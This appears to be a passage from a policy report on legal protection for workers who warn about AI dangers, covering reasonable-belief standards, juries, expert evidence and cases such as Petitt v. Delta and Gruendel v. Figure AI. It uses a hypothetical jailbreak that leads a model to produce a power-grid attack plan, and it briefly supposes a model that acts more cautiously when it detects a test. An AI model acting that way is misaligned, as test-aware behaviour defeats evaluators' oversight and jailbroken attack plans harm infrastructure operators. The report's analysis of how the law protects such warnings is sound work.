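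Ganz and Koch also worked with Gitau and colleagues on an analysis of S.1792, in which they credit the bill with already meeting best practice on reasonable belief. That is generous, because the bill doesn't specify whose reasoning counts. If its supporters want the measure to be a specialist peer, they should ask Congress to write that into the bill.

### When expertise counts against the worker

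Laura Waldon was an administrator at Stewart Enterprises, a funeral and cemetery company in New Orleans, and had been a certified public accountant since 1999. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff had issued guidance that listed companies should count revenue from a sale only after delivering the goods. Waldon saw internal accounts that did not follow this guidance, feared that the company was overstating its profit, and told the chief accounting officer. Waldon later left during a round of about 300 job cuts. Waldon and two colleagues claimed retaliation, and the case is named after one of those colleagues, Patricia Allen.

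In *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), the Fifth Circuit upheld a finding that Waldon's belief was unreasonable. Stewart's internal accounts did not have to follow the guidance because the company did not submit them to the SEC, and Waldon knew this. The court assessed the belief "from the perspective of an accounting expert", who could have checked the company's public filings for violations. It expressly left open whether the law would have protected a layperson who made the same complaint.

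The Employment Law Group's *The Umpires Strike Back* calls this an "unduly high standard" that will probably defeat many meritorious claims. The duty to check is demanding, but Waldon's case is a poor test of it, because anyone who knew the accounts were exempt, accountant or not, would have had trouble justifying the complaint. The court also had to accept the administrative law judge's finding if substantial evidence supported it, and acknowledged that reasonable minds could disagree.

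Specialists can also lose when they make claims outside their speciality. Chris Ronnie, a senior financial analyst at Office Depot, found a significant error in the company's estimates of how much business it kept after closing a store. He alleged that the company had manipulated the data to mislead people, but had no evidence. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Eleventh Circuit Adopts Employer-Friendly Standard for Establishing Key Element*, the court applied the training-and-experience measure in 2023 and dismissed the allegation as "mere speculation". Similarly, an AI evaluator may be an expert on what a model does but have no special insight into why a company released it.

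### Korashi and the duty to look at the records

British judges have explained most clearly why expertise can both help and hurt someone who raises a concern. Ihab Korashi, an obstetrician and gynaecologist at a Welsh hospital trust, believed that a consultant there, whom the judgment calls Mr A, was not competent. Korashi reported the treatment of six patients to the doctors' regulator in 2005, told the police a year later that Mr A was responsible for four deaths, and then gave the trust a list of 120 patients.

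In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), the Employment Appeal Tribunal imagined a healthy young man who dies on the operating table during treatment for a sports injury. A layperson might reasonably think somebody was at fault. An experienced surgeon, who knows the risks of the operation and perhaps what happened during it, might reasonably disagree. The tribunal said the surgeon's opinion deserves respect because of that experience, but it also expects a surgeon to look at all the material, including the patient's records, before reporting.

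Korashi lost partly on this point. Mr A had not operated on three of the four patients who died. A professor from another hospital reviewed the cases and thought Korashi had gone to the police without knowing what was in the hospital records. The tribunal held that a doctor who had not examined the records could not reasonably believe the allegation. The claims also failed because the law at the time required good faith, and the first tribunal had found that Korashi was personally hostile towards Mr A.

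Korashi's general worry had some basis. Mr A had agreed to limit his surgery to benign cases, and a team from the doctors' professional college had recommended two years of retraining. A specialist can be right that there is a problem and still make a specific accusation that a careful colleague would have checked first. At an AI company, an engineer might have good reason to distrust a model's safeguards without having good reason to blame them for a particular attack.

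However, an employer's disagreement alone should not make an expert's belief unreasonable. The U.S. Department of Labor digest describes an airline employee who refused to fly an aircraft with a faulty power-assist system on its passenger door. The airline had formally deferred the repair and tried to convince the employee that the aircraft was safe. The review board still found the safety concern reasonable.

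### Three workers, one model

Suppose three people in the running example all report that, after a simple jailbreak, the model wrote a detailed plan for attacking a power company's network. One is a red-team tester, whose job is to attack the model and find out what it will do. Another is a product manager preparing the release. The third is a contractor who labels samples of the model's output as acceptable or harmful.

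The tester would have to show that a competent tester could draw the same conclusion from the logs. The tester would need to explain how often the jailbreak worked, what help the model received and why the plan would work on a real network. Using a specialist peer as the measure helps the tester here, because a peer who has read as many model outputs can recognise a superficial refusal that a neutral observer would miss. But if testers routinely rerun an attack without hints before reporting it, and this one did not, the company has an argument like the one that defeated Waldon. The company may also argue that the tester was merely doing the job. Ganz and Koch want legislation to rule out that defence, because testers raise concerns as a routine part of their work.

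A product manager should only have to read the testers' summary sensibly and, if it was unclear, ask one of them what it meant, not interpret the logs. If the head of security has told the manager that the problem is fixed, someone without technical training would usually be right to accept this. The manager would then need a reason for doubt, such as a tester's objection or a launch date that left no time for the repair. Managers may also know more than testers about how the company responded, which is part of the question under S.1792.

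The labelling contractor has seen the plan and perhaps nothing else. The contractor resembles the layperson in the tribunal's example, and could argue that the plan looked usable and that the company's own labelling instructions put such outputs in the most serious category. Nobody could expect the contractor to check test records that the company keeps from contractors. But a single output gives little idea of how easily others could obtain it or whether the attack would work, so the contractor may struggle to show a danger that is substantial and specific. If the contractor used to defend power networks, the comparison would be with a specialist instead of a layperson, because the standard depends on the worker's training and experience, not the job title.

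This matters only if the contractor is covered. S.1792 includes independent contractors, but an employee of an outside labelling firm would probably face the same gap in coverage as the staff of independent testing organisations.

The three could therefore send identical reports and get different results. The law might protect the contractor's mistaken alarm but not the tester's, if the tester could have discovered the mistake in an afternoon. This is defensible because each worker is expected to do only what they were able to do. But it gives the people whose warnings are most valuable the most ways to lose protection, and a cautious tester might spend weeks on extra checks while the release went ahead. Legislators could limit the harm by requiring only the checks that a peer would have made in the time available.

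### Finding the peer

Medicine and accounting have large professions with recognised qualifications and published standards. AI safety has little of this. Ganz and Koch observe that people outside the companies that build the technology rarely understand it. If so, many of the people who could testify to what a competent tester would have believed work for the company being sued or for one of its competitors.

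Employees also have money at stake. The guide cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. A colleague who testifies that the model was safe enough to release may be sincere, but a finding that it was dangerous could reduce the value of the colleague's shares. The disinterested observer test at least excludes people with such interests, while the definition of a specialist peer covers training and circumstances but not loyalties.

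It is also unclear how closely the peer should resemble the worker. Red-team testers include network engineers, biologists and linguists, so a peer who is simply "someone who works in AI" may know nothing about power networks. But a peer who shares every detail of a worker's background will probably share the worker's mistakes too, and almost any sincere belief will look reasonable. A tester trained among researchers who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe might also argue that this expectation is part of the training. The best answer is a peer with the worker's knowledge and skills but not the worker's convictions, though these can be hard to separate in a young field.

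Defenders of the standard can reply that the peer is imaginary, so nobody needs to find one. A qualified outsider can testify as an expert witness about what someone with the worker's training would have concluded from the evidence. Korashi's case worked roughly like this, with a professor from another hospital reviewing the deaths. A university researcher or a former tester with no shares in the company could do the same for a jailbreak, if the adjudicator admits the evidence and the company has to hand over the logs.

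This reply is convincing for the running example, because many people outside AI companies know how to attack and defend a network. But the outsider would have to judge only what someone in the worker's position could reasonably have concluded at the time. An expert who spends a month with the full test records may easily forget how little the product manager saw.

Outside experts are less useful when the concern depends on long familiarity with one model. Suppose a tester concludes from months of reading a model's outputs that it behaves more cautiously when it seems to detect a test. Most people with similar experience of that model will work for its developer, or for an outside evaluator that depends on the developer for access. An independent expert could check whether the tester's method was sound, but might not be able to tell whether the pattern was real.

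## Juries hearing rival experts

An outside expert who finds the worker's method sound still has to convince whoever decides the case, and the company will usually call an expert of its own. Under S.1792, the decision could fall to a jury of six to twelve members of the public, some of whom may never have heard of a jailbreak. A worker can seek a jury trial if the Labor Department takes more than 180 days to decide the complaint. Before trial, a judge decides whether there is anything for jurors to decide and which experts they will hear.

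### The case for jurors

The U.S. Senate bill lets either side ask for a jury but gives no reasons. The choice follows recent practice. Congress added an express right to a jury to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2010, and the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that represents whistleblowers, has long campaigned for jury trials.

Supporters of juries value their independence most. Jurors serve for one case, so they don't need the company's cooperation next year, as a regulator might, and no minister or agency head can reassign them. Lawyers can also question jurors beforehand and remove anyone with an obvious stake. That may be difficult in Northern California, where many people work for technology companies or are married to someone who does, but it is easier than finding a neutral AI specialist.

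A second argument for juries is that engineering alone can't settle whether a risk is "substantial". An engineer may be able to estimate that a model gives an attacker a one-in-a-thousand chance of blacking out a city, but the people who would lose their electricity have as good a claim as anyone to decide whether that chance is tolerable. This is a strong argument for letting the public set safety policy, but only a moderate one here, because jurors in a retaliation case decide whether the worker could reasonably have thought the risk substantial, not whether to accept it. A juror who fears AI may find almost any alarm reasonable, while one who uses a chatbot every day may find almost none reasonable.

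The judge's instructions are supposed to guide the jury's decision. In the podcast *A Right to Warn* (Rozenshtein, Bullock and Patja, 2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explained that the phrase "substantial and specific danger" is meant to filter out vague worries about future systems. His example was a Google employee who said that an early chatbot was sentient. But S.1792 does not define the phrase, so a judge would have to borrow an explanation from cases about federal employees or write a new one.

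Advocates also like the openness of a trial. Managers have to explain under oath why they released the model, each side cross-examines the other's experts, and reporters can watch. But the company will ask the judge to seal technical details, and it may be able to keep the case from jurors altogether. S.1792 protects only a "lawful act". Federal trade secrets law has an exception for people who report lawbreaking, but, as Bullock pointed out, it doesn't mention people who report a danger that breaks no law. A company could therefore argue that giving secret test results to an agency was unlawful and so unprotected. Bullock thought a judge might reject this argument on public policy grounds, as some courts did before the exception existed. Congress could remove the doubt with a one-sentence amendment.

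Only about one federal civil case in a hundred reaches trial, so juries influence most claims indirectly, through the verdict each side's lawyers expect when they negotiate a settlement.

### Ending the case before trial

A company that doesn't want a jury to hear the case will ask for summary judgment, a ruling that no reasonable jury could find for the worker. The judge must read the disputed evidence in the worker's favour and may not decide which witnesses to believe. To assess the worker's belief, the judge asks whether a reasonable juror could find that a reasonable person in the worker's position could have seen a danger. Both the juror's finding and the worker's belief need only be reasonable, so a judge who thinks the worker was probably wrong should usually still let the case go ahead.

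Judges can end whistleblower cases before they reach a jury. David Livingston managed training at a Wyeth plant that made a vaccine for children, and complained that the plant was behind on required staff training. In *Livingston v. Wyeth* (2008), the Fourth Circuit upheld summary judgment for the company because Livingston could not reasonably have believed that the training problems amounted to shareholder fraud. But a jury found for Rhinehimer, the financial adviser who suspected a colleague of cheating an elderly client, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the verdict.

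Livingston lost because a safety problem did not fit a fraud statute. A law that protects warnings of danger would remove that obstacle but create others. Under S.1792, a judge could end a case if nobody could reasonably call the danger specific or think the company's response inadequate. The judge can also overturn a verdict that the evidence could not support.

If the worker has a qualified expert who explains why the test results were alarming, summary judgment on whether the worker's belief was reasonable becomes hard to justify, even if the company's expert disagrees. The company's best option is then to ask the court to exclude the worker's expert.

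### Choosing the experts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The side that calls an expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

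An amendment added the words "more likely than not" to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 in December 2023. The burden already existed, but the committee that drafted the amendment explained that many judges had ignored it, admitting shaky opinions and leaving jurors to discount them. The amendment also reworded the rule's last condition to stop experts with a sound method from claiming more than the method supports. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), a case about weedkiller and cancer, the Ninth Circuit said the rule contains no presumption in favour of admitting an expert. Its interpretation would apply to most federal suits against AI developers.

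Judges assess whether a method is reliable by starting from five factors that the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court added that the factors also apply to engineers and to people whose expertise comes from experience, but that judges may drop any that don't suit the subject. AI evidence would meet some of the factors better than others.

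| Factor | Red-team result | Capability evaluation | Expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Others can repeat the attack if the company kept that version of the model | Others can rerun the tasks and compare scores | Impossible before the event |
| Peer review | Rare, since most reports stay inside the company | Common for public benchmarks, rare for private tests | Journals publish the arguments but seldom the specific forecast |
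| Error rate | Testers can count successes, but seldom know how many would work outside the lab | Testers can measure variation between runs, but not easily how well scores predict harm | Unknown, unless the expert has a record of scored forecasts |
| Standards | Few shared protocols | Fixed tasks and scoring, though settings differ | Almost none |
| General acceptance | Wide as proof that an attack is possible | Wide for comparing models, disputed as a measure of danger | Specialists disagree |

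Suppose the jailbreak in the running example worked in 5 of 500 red-team attempts. The company's expert tells the jury that the safeguards held 99 percent of the time. The worker's expert replies that attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. But with only five successes in the test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 percent, which puts that chance anywhere from about 60 to more than 99 percent. Real attempts also aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and companies ban accounts.

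The error rate relevant under *Daubert* is how often an attack plan that the testers scored as a success would fail against a real network, and none of these numbers measures that. If nobody has measured it, the judge could still let the expert testify that the jailbreak works and how often, but exclude testimony about how many power stations it would shut down.

A capability evaluation, which scores a fixed set of tasks the same way each time, looks more like the science that judges are used to. Its weak point is the inference from test results to what would happen in the real world. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals at work, and his experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice had received massive doses. The Supreme Court let the trial judge exclude the experts' opinions because only their own word connected the data to the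 conclusion. A company could raise the same objection to a test in which a model broke into an undefended replica of a utility's network. The expert for the worker who raised the concern would need evidence that the result applies to real networks, such as a comparison of the replica with them or records of similar attacks that succeeded.

An expert's prediction of catastrophe does badly on nearly every reliability factor. *Kumho Tire* leaves some room for predictions based on long experience, but a judge will question whether anyone has relevant experience of an event that has never happened. This could matter a great deal under SB 53, because a worker will usually need a forecast to meet its casualty or damage threshold.

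### Proving a reasonable belief takes less

Most of these difficulties come from asking an expert to prove that the model was dangerous. The worker only has to prove that believing this was reasonable, so a careful lawyer will ask the expert to testify about how the profession works. The expert can explain what testers look for in a red-team report, how much weight they give to a success rate of 1 percent, and whether a competent tester could have read these results as a serious warning. Doctors give similar evidence in malpractice cases when they describe what a competent surgeon would have done, and nobody expects them to provide an error rate for it.

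General acceptance also becomes easier to show. Specialists may disagree about whether a capability evaluation measures real danger but still agree that developers use such evaluations to decide what to release. A worker has a strong case that their alarm at a result was reasonable if the company treats that result as a reason for delay.

Other evidence becomes admissible too. Suppose a colleague had written to the worker that the model would "take down a grid by Christmas". The hearsay rule would normally keep that message from the jury as proof that the model could do it, but the rule doesn't apply if the worker offers the message to explain why they were worried. Workers can also describe what they saw and what they concluded from it without qualifying as experts, as long as jurors hear this as an account of the belief and not as proof of the danger.

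Jurors may find it hard to separate whether a worker's concern was reasonable from whether it was correct. After listening to two experts argue for a week about whether a model could cripple a power company, they may well vote for whichever side they think was right about the model. Companies have every reason to focus the trial on that question. A judge can reduce the problem by telling jurors plainly, before the experts testify and again at the end, that the worker can win even if the model was safe.

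In a spring 2026 trial in Oakland, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited what an expert could tell jurors about AI danger. Elon Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its non-profit mission, and he called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as an expert. Russell had discussed the risk of human extinction in pre-trial testimony, but the judge ruled that he could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios in front of the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Russell did tell jurors about cybersecurity threats, misalignment, and the dangers of a winner-take-all race. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* observes that none of this showed that OpenAI had broken a particular commitment.

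Judges may still let juries hear about AI danger in other cases. The technology was not on trial in that case, and the judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by its risks, SecurityWeek reported. In a retaliation claim over a warning, the danger would be a central issue, and a judge would need a reason under Rule 702 to exclude the same testimony.

Russell charged $5,000 an hour. At that rate, 100 hours of reading logs, writing a report and testifying would cost $500,000. Few dismissed engineers could risk losing that much, though most experts charge far less.

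The nine jurors in Oakland first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time, and after two hours they found that he had not, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They therefore never had to weigh Russell's testimony. Their verdict was only advisory, though the judge accepted it. A jury under S.1792 would have real authority, but it too might decide a case on a point that required no science, such as the employer's motive.

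### Experts appointed by the court

Rule 706 lets a judge appoint an expert whom neither side has hired. The judge can ask both sides for names or choose someone else. The expert reports any findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert before trial and in front of the jury. The judge decides whether to tell jurors that the court appointed the expert. In an ordinary civil case, the parties pay in shares the judge sets, so a judge could make an AI company pay the whole cost.

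Judges seldom appoint their own experts, although doing so looks like an obvious remedy for a contest between hired ones. When the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed trial judges for a report published in 1993, only about a fifth of those who replied had ever appointed an expert. The best-known example since then came from lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to review the evidence that the implants caused disease. They took about two years and found little support for the claim.

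A dismissed worker can't easily wait two years, and the judge would also have to find a neutral specialist. Jurors may assume the court's expert is right, which would be especially harmful if the judge asked the wrong question. An expert who reported that the model was safe would not have addressed whether the worker's belief was reasonable, but the worker would probably still lose. The judge should therefore ask the expert about the worker's belief, and provide only the material the worker had.

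### How well jurors and judges handle science

The oldest large study comparing juries with judges gives limited support to critics of juries, who assume that judges would do better. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges across the United States how they would have decided cases that juries had decided in their courtrooms. In about 4,000 civil trials, judge and jury agreed on who should win about 78 percent of the time. Each found for the plaintiff in a little over half the cases, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. When they disagreed, juries were only slightly more likely than judges to favour the plaintiff.

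Kalven and Zeisel also studied 3,576 criminal trials and found that judges and juries did not disagree more often when the evidence was difficult. Eisenberg and colleagues repeated that part of the work in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), using more than 300 trials from four places. They found almost the same rate of agreement, and little sign that complicated evidence increased disagreement. If difficult evidence had confused jurors, their verdicts should have differed from the judges' more often in those cases. But agreement does not show that the verdicts were right, because a judge and jury can misunderstand an expert in the same way.

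Experiments can test jurors' accuracy directly, because the researchers know which evidence is flawed. *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez, 2009) describes an experiment in which 248 people eligible for jury service read a summary of a child abuse case. In the summary, an expert described a study of children's memory. Some participants read about a sound study, and others about one with no control group, a confounding factor or a biased experimenter. Participants rated the study lower if it had no control group, but not if it had either of the other two flaws.

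The legal system relies on opposing experts to expose such flaws. Levett and Kovera tested this in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008) by varying the quality of one expert's research and whether a second expert criticised it. The second expert made participants more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but did not help them tell good research from bad. This is discouraging for whistleblowers, who have to prove that their belief was reasonable, because a company could benefit from an expert who merely persuaded jurors that nobody really knows.

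Jurors who cannot follow an expert's testimony may judge it by the expert's credentials. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Cooper, Bennett and Sukel showed mock jurors a trial about an industrial chemical. Participants found highly technical testimony more persuasive if the expert had impressive credentials, but credentials made little difference when the expert used simpler language. A self-taught red-team tester with no doctorate should therefore explain a jailbreak as plainly as possible.

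Judges have shown similar weaknesses. For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski and colleagues asked 400 state trial judges about each *Daubert* factor and how they would apply it. Most judges agreed that they should screen scientific evidence. About 70 percent clearly understood peer review, and about 80 percent clearly understood general acceptance. But only about 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea behind the testing factor, and 4 percent understood error rates. Nearly half said their education had not prepared them for the range of scientific evidence they saw.

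That survey is now 25 years old, and a judge who cannot define falsifiability in an interview might still notice a bad study in a case file. But when Kovera and McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges the same kinds of flawed and sound research for *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), neither the flaws nor the lack of peer review had much effect on whether the judges would admit it.

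None of this work involved AI. Participants judged psychology and toxicology, usually alone and from a short summary or video, whereas real jurors deliberate and hear days of explanation. Jurors may also have much stronger feelings about AI than about research on children's memory. Most importantly, the researchers tested whether people could detect bad science or reach the right verdict, not whether they could tell if someone else's mistaken belief was reasonable. Judging reasonableness may be easier, because people judge each other's mistakes all the time. Jurors handled science imperfectly in these studies, but no one has yet shown that generalist judges do much better. The research therefore gives little reason to prefer a judge without technical training to a jury, though it leaves open whether a technical specialist would do better than either.

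### Gruendel v. Figure AI

A pending lawsuit could put some of these questions to a jury. Figure AI, a California company that builds AI-controlled humanoid robots, dismissed its head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, in September 2025. On 21 November, Gruendel sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports, and asked for a jury trial.

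Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes the complaint in detail, though the complaint contains only Gruendel's side. Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. In July 2025 he measured how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. By his account, it moved at "super-human speed" and struck with twenty times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep and narrowly missing an employee.

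Gruendel says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, and got no reply. He then told the chief engineer that staff needed to be kept away from the robots. According to the complaint, the company began work on an emergency stop button but later largely abandoned it, and removed a safety feature because someone disliked how it looked.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" the claims in court. Figure had not yet filed a response when Kalil (2025) wrote *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, shortly after the suit began. Particle News' *Melania Trump debuts Figure AI humanoid at White House education summit* still described the suit as pending around March 2026, and there was no public finding on the allegations at that point.

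The legal claims rest on California law, according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case. Gruendel relies mainly on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, so he must show reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law, not merely that its robots were dangerous. He should be able to do this for the risk to staff, because California requires employers to provide a safe workplace. The risk to families who might one day have a robot at home is harder to connect to a legal violation. Gruendel also alleges that Figure weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors, and that he told managers this could look fraudulent, which gives him another possible violation to cite.

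The note adds that section 98.6 of the same code presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of certain complaints about working conditions. That resembles the presumption Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add to S.1792. Gruendel was dismissed about five weeks after the impact tests.

The science in this case is much easier for jurors than the science in the running example. Instruments can measure force, another engineer can repeat the test, and published standards for robots that work beside people set limits on how hard they may press or strike. Gruendel's measurements should therefore satisfy most of the *Daubert* factors if he ran the tests properly. Repeating them may now be harder, because in September 2026 Figure melted down most of its old Figure 02 robots to protect the details of their hardware, though it may have kept the units that matter to the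 lawsuit.

The experts would have more to argue about on likelihood than on force. A car can also fracture a skull, but its danger depends on how often it hits someone. Figure's expert could say that the robot never moves at test speed near people. Gruendel's could point to the refrigerator, and to the difficulty of predicting what a robot will do when a learned system chooses its movements. Jurors could ask whether an engineer with more than twenty years in robot safety, who had those measurements and knew about a near miss, could reasonably think that the company was exposing its staff to unlawful risks. They could answer that without deciding which expert was right about the robot. If the allegations are accurate, it is hard to see how a jury could say no.

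Figure's better defence is probably that it dismissed Gruendel for other reasons, which jurors can judge without an expert. They would hear that he received a $10,000 raise and a warm review the day after the impact test. They would also hear that, according to the complaint, the company attributed the dismissal to a "change in business direction", and that its spokesperson later gave CNBC a different reason. A jury may treat a changed explanation as a sign that neither version is true. Figure could answer with records of poor work, if it has them. It might also produce a LinkedIn post from June 2025, quoted by Kalil, in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach". But that post was about batteries and came before the impact tests.

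A lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI may be a closer test for AI models. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns about the Grok chatbot to company leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). Kim says he repeatedly complained that the company was not giving safety enough priority. Whether a company gives safety enough priority is harder to measure than the force of a blow to a refrigerator, and a jury would need to know which risks Kim described and what evidence he had for them.

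Kim sued in a California state court, where claims under SB 53 would also go. Nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case there, while a federal jury must normally be unanimous, so a worker in state court can win even if three jurors disagree. California has not adopted *Daubert*, but its judges also exclude speculative opinions, and they require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted among specialists. A judge who applied that requirement strictly could exclude evidence from a new method of testing models because specialists had not yet had time to agree on it.

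## Administrative law judges at the Department of Labor

If a worker keeps a claim under S.1792 or the Great American AI Act draft at the Labor Department, an administrative law judge would hear it. Both texts use the procedure in section 42121(b), which Congress created in 2000 for airline workers who report safety violations. The department's judges have therefore decided claims under that procedure for about 25 years.

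### The case for a judge who knows retaliation

A Labor Department judge may hear dozens of retaliation claims, while most jurors will hear only one. That experience helps most in judging the employer's motive. A judge who has seen many dismissals will be quick to notice a bad review written a week after a complaint, or a rule that managers enforced against only one person. *AIR21 Policies*, an archived digest of aviation rulings, quotes a judge who explained that airlines are tempted to retaliate because pilots have to report irregularities, but managers want flights to leave on time and repairs cause delays. An AI company has much the same conflict when it has set a launch date and a tester wants another month.

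Judges must also give written reasons, whereas a jury may announce little more than who won and how much they were awarded. In *Petitt v. Delta Air Lines*, the judge took more than 110 pages to explain which witnesses to believe and why, which gave the losing side specific reasons to challenge on appeal. The U.S. Department of Labor publishes its aviation decisions. Unlike jury verdicts, a similar collection of AI decisions could gradually give testers examples of concerns that judges found reasonable or unreasonable.

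The agency is cheaper in some ways, but a long hearing can still be expensive. The agency charges no filing fee, and under section 42121(b) a losing worker owes the employer at most $1,000 in legal fees, and only if the complaint was frivolous or in bad faith. However, the *Petitt* hearing took nine days and produced about 2,000 pages of transcript and more than 300 exhibits. A dispute between AI experts could easily be as long.

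### How the hearing works

The judge hears the case afresh rather than reviewing the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's investigation for mistakes. This matters because the investigation may be wrong or may have missed evidence. In *Petitt*, the investigators found too little evidence of a violation and dismissed the complaint, but the pilot asked for a hearing and won.

Before the hearing, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The judge in *Petitt* made Delta's chief executive give a deposition over the company's objection, though the testimony was of little use.

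Formal rules of evidence do not apply to aviation retaliation hearings. The department's regulations require judges to seek the most probative evidence and let them exclude anything irrelevant or repetitive. A judge can therefore hear an expert whose method might fail the *Daubert* test in federal court, and then decide how much weight to give the opinion. In the running example, the judge would probably let the worker's expert predict how many power stations an attack would disable. The judge could also treat the colleague's message about taking down a grid as some evidence of what the model can do.

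Looser evidence rules help the worker most when a federal judge might have excluded the worker's only expert and ended the case. They also help the company, because its weak experts can testify too. Judges still exclude some evidence, however. The *Petitt* judge refused to admit a settlement between Illinois regulators and Delta's psychiatrist over an evaluation of another pilot. The psychiatrist had neither admitted nor denied the allegations in that settlement.

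Anyone with useful knowledge from training or experience can testify as an expert, so a self-taught red-team tester would qualify as readily as a professor. The judge considers how well a witness knows the subject, whether other evidence supports the testimony, how the witness behaves, and whether the witness has ties to a party or an interest in the result. A judge could therefore let an engineer who owns stock in the AI company testify, then explain in writing how much the stock reduced the engineer's credibility.

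The Administrative Review Board decides questions of law for itself but accepts the judge's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The appeals courts then defer to the board. The judge's later order in the same case, *Order Granting Complainant's Motion to Direct Respondent to Publish and Post* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022), quotes a ruling that a court must uphold supported findings even if it "would justifiably have made a different choice".

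### Petitt v. Delta Air Lines

In January 2016, Karlene Petitt, a Delta first officer, gave two senior captains a 43-page report on the airline's safety culture. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020), she described pilots flying while tired, inadequate training, and managers discouraging staff from reporting problems. In March, a Delta equal-opportunity manager interviewed her for about three hours and reported concerns about her mental state. One of the captains, Jim Graham, then referred her for a psychiatric evaluation under the pilots' union contract. Delta stopped her from flying, and the process lasted 21 months.

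Delta's chosen psychiatrist, David Altman, diagnosed Petitt with bipolar disorder. A panel at the Mayo Clinic, acting as her own examiner, disagreed. The contract provided for a third opinion in such cases, so the two examiners chose a neutral doctor, who also found her fit to fly.

The administrative law judge, Scott Morris, gave Altman's opinion "very little weight". Altman was a board-certified psychiatrist, but most of his work with pilots concerned drugs and alcohol. When Morris asked where to find the federal medical standards for pilots, Altman did not know. Altman had pressed Delta's lawyer and managers for information but made little effort to get similar detail from Petitt, and he had not interviewed the people who worked with her every day. He had also treated her ability to combine a career with raising small children as a possible sign of mania, although her children were by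 then adults.

Most of these objections concern how Altman reached the diagnosis, and a judge without psychiatric training can assess that. Morris also had two other medical opinions that agreed with each other. Few AI workers have a contract that provides a neutral expert, so a judge in an AI case may have only one expert from each side, both using plausible methods.

Morris also relied on his own impression of Petitt during the hearing. He found her alert and confident, sometimes almost cocky, and saw nothing like what the manager had reported. Her demeanor was some evidence of her state of mind, although a psychiatrist might object that someone who was well in 2019 could have been ill in 2016. In an AI case, a judge would learn almost nothing about whether the model was dangerous from his impression of the worker.

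The timing of the referral probably hurt Delta's case more than the psychiatric evidence did. Delta said the March interview was the only reason for the referral, but Graham had already considered a referral in November 2015, six days after Petitt emailed a manager about "fear based tactics" and asked for a meeting. Morris concluded that her safety complaints had contributed to the referral.

Delta conceded that the law protected the January report, so Morris did not have to choose between experts on whether the airline was safe. He still had to decide whether the law protected the November email, and he found Petitt's concerns reasonable because she was a proficient pilot and other people shared them. His reasoning resembles the rule that the Federal Circuit rejected in White's case. A Labor Department judge might be impressed that several testers at an AI company were worried, without looking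 closely at their evidence.

Morris awarded $500,000 for distress and damage to reputation, plus back pay and higher future pay, and ordered Delta to send the decision to its pilots. Delta denied wrongdoing, according to AVweb's *Tribunal Rules Delta 'Retaliated' Against Pilot For Safety Report*. S.1792 would probably allow a similar order against an AI company, because it lets the Secretary of Labor add any "appropriate remedy". Having to send such a ruling to its whole staff could hurt a company that competes for safety researchers more than the money would.

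In March 2022 the board upheld the finding of retaliation, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's summary of the appeal. It cancelled the $500,000 because Petitt had offered no medical evidence or family testimony about her distress, and the extra future pay because it would have left her better off than before the retaliation. The board also rejected Morris's view that every psychiatric referral harms a pilot enough to count as punishment, but agreed that this one did because Delta had acted in bad faith.

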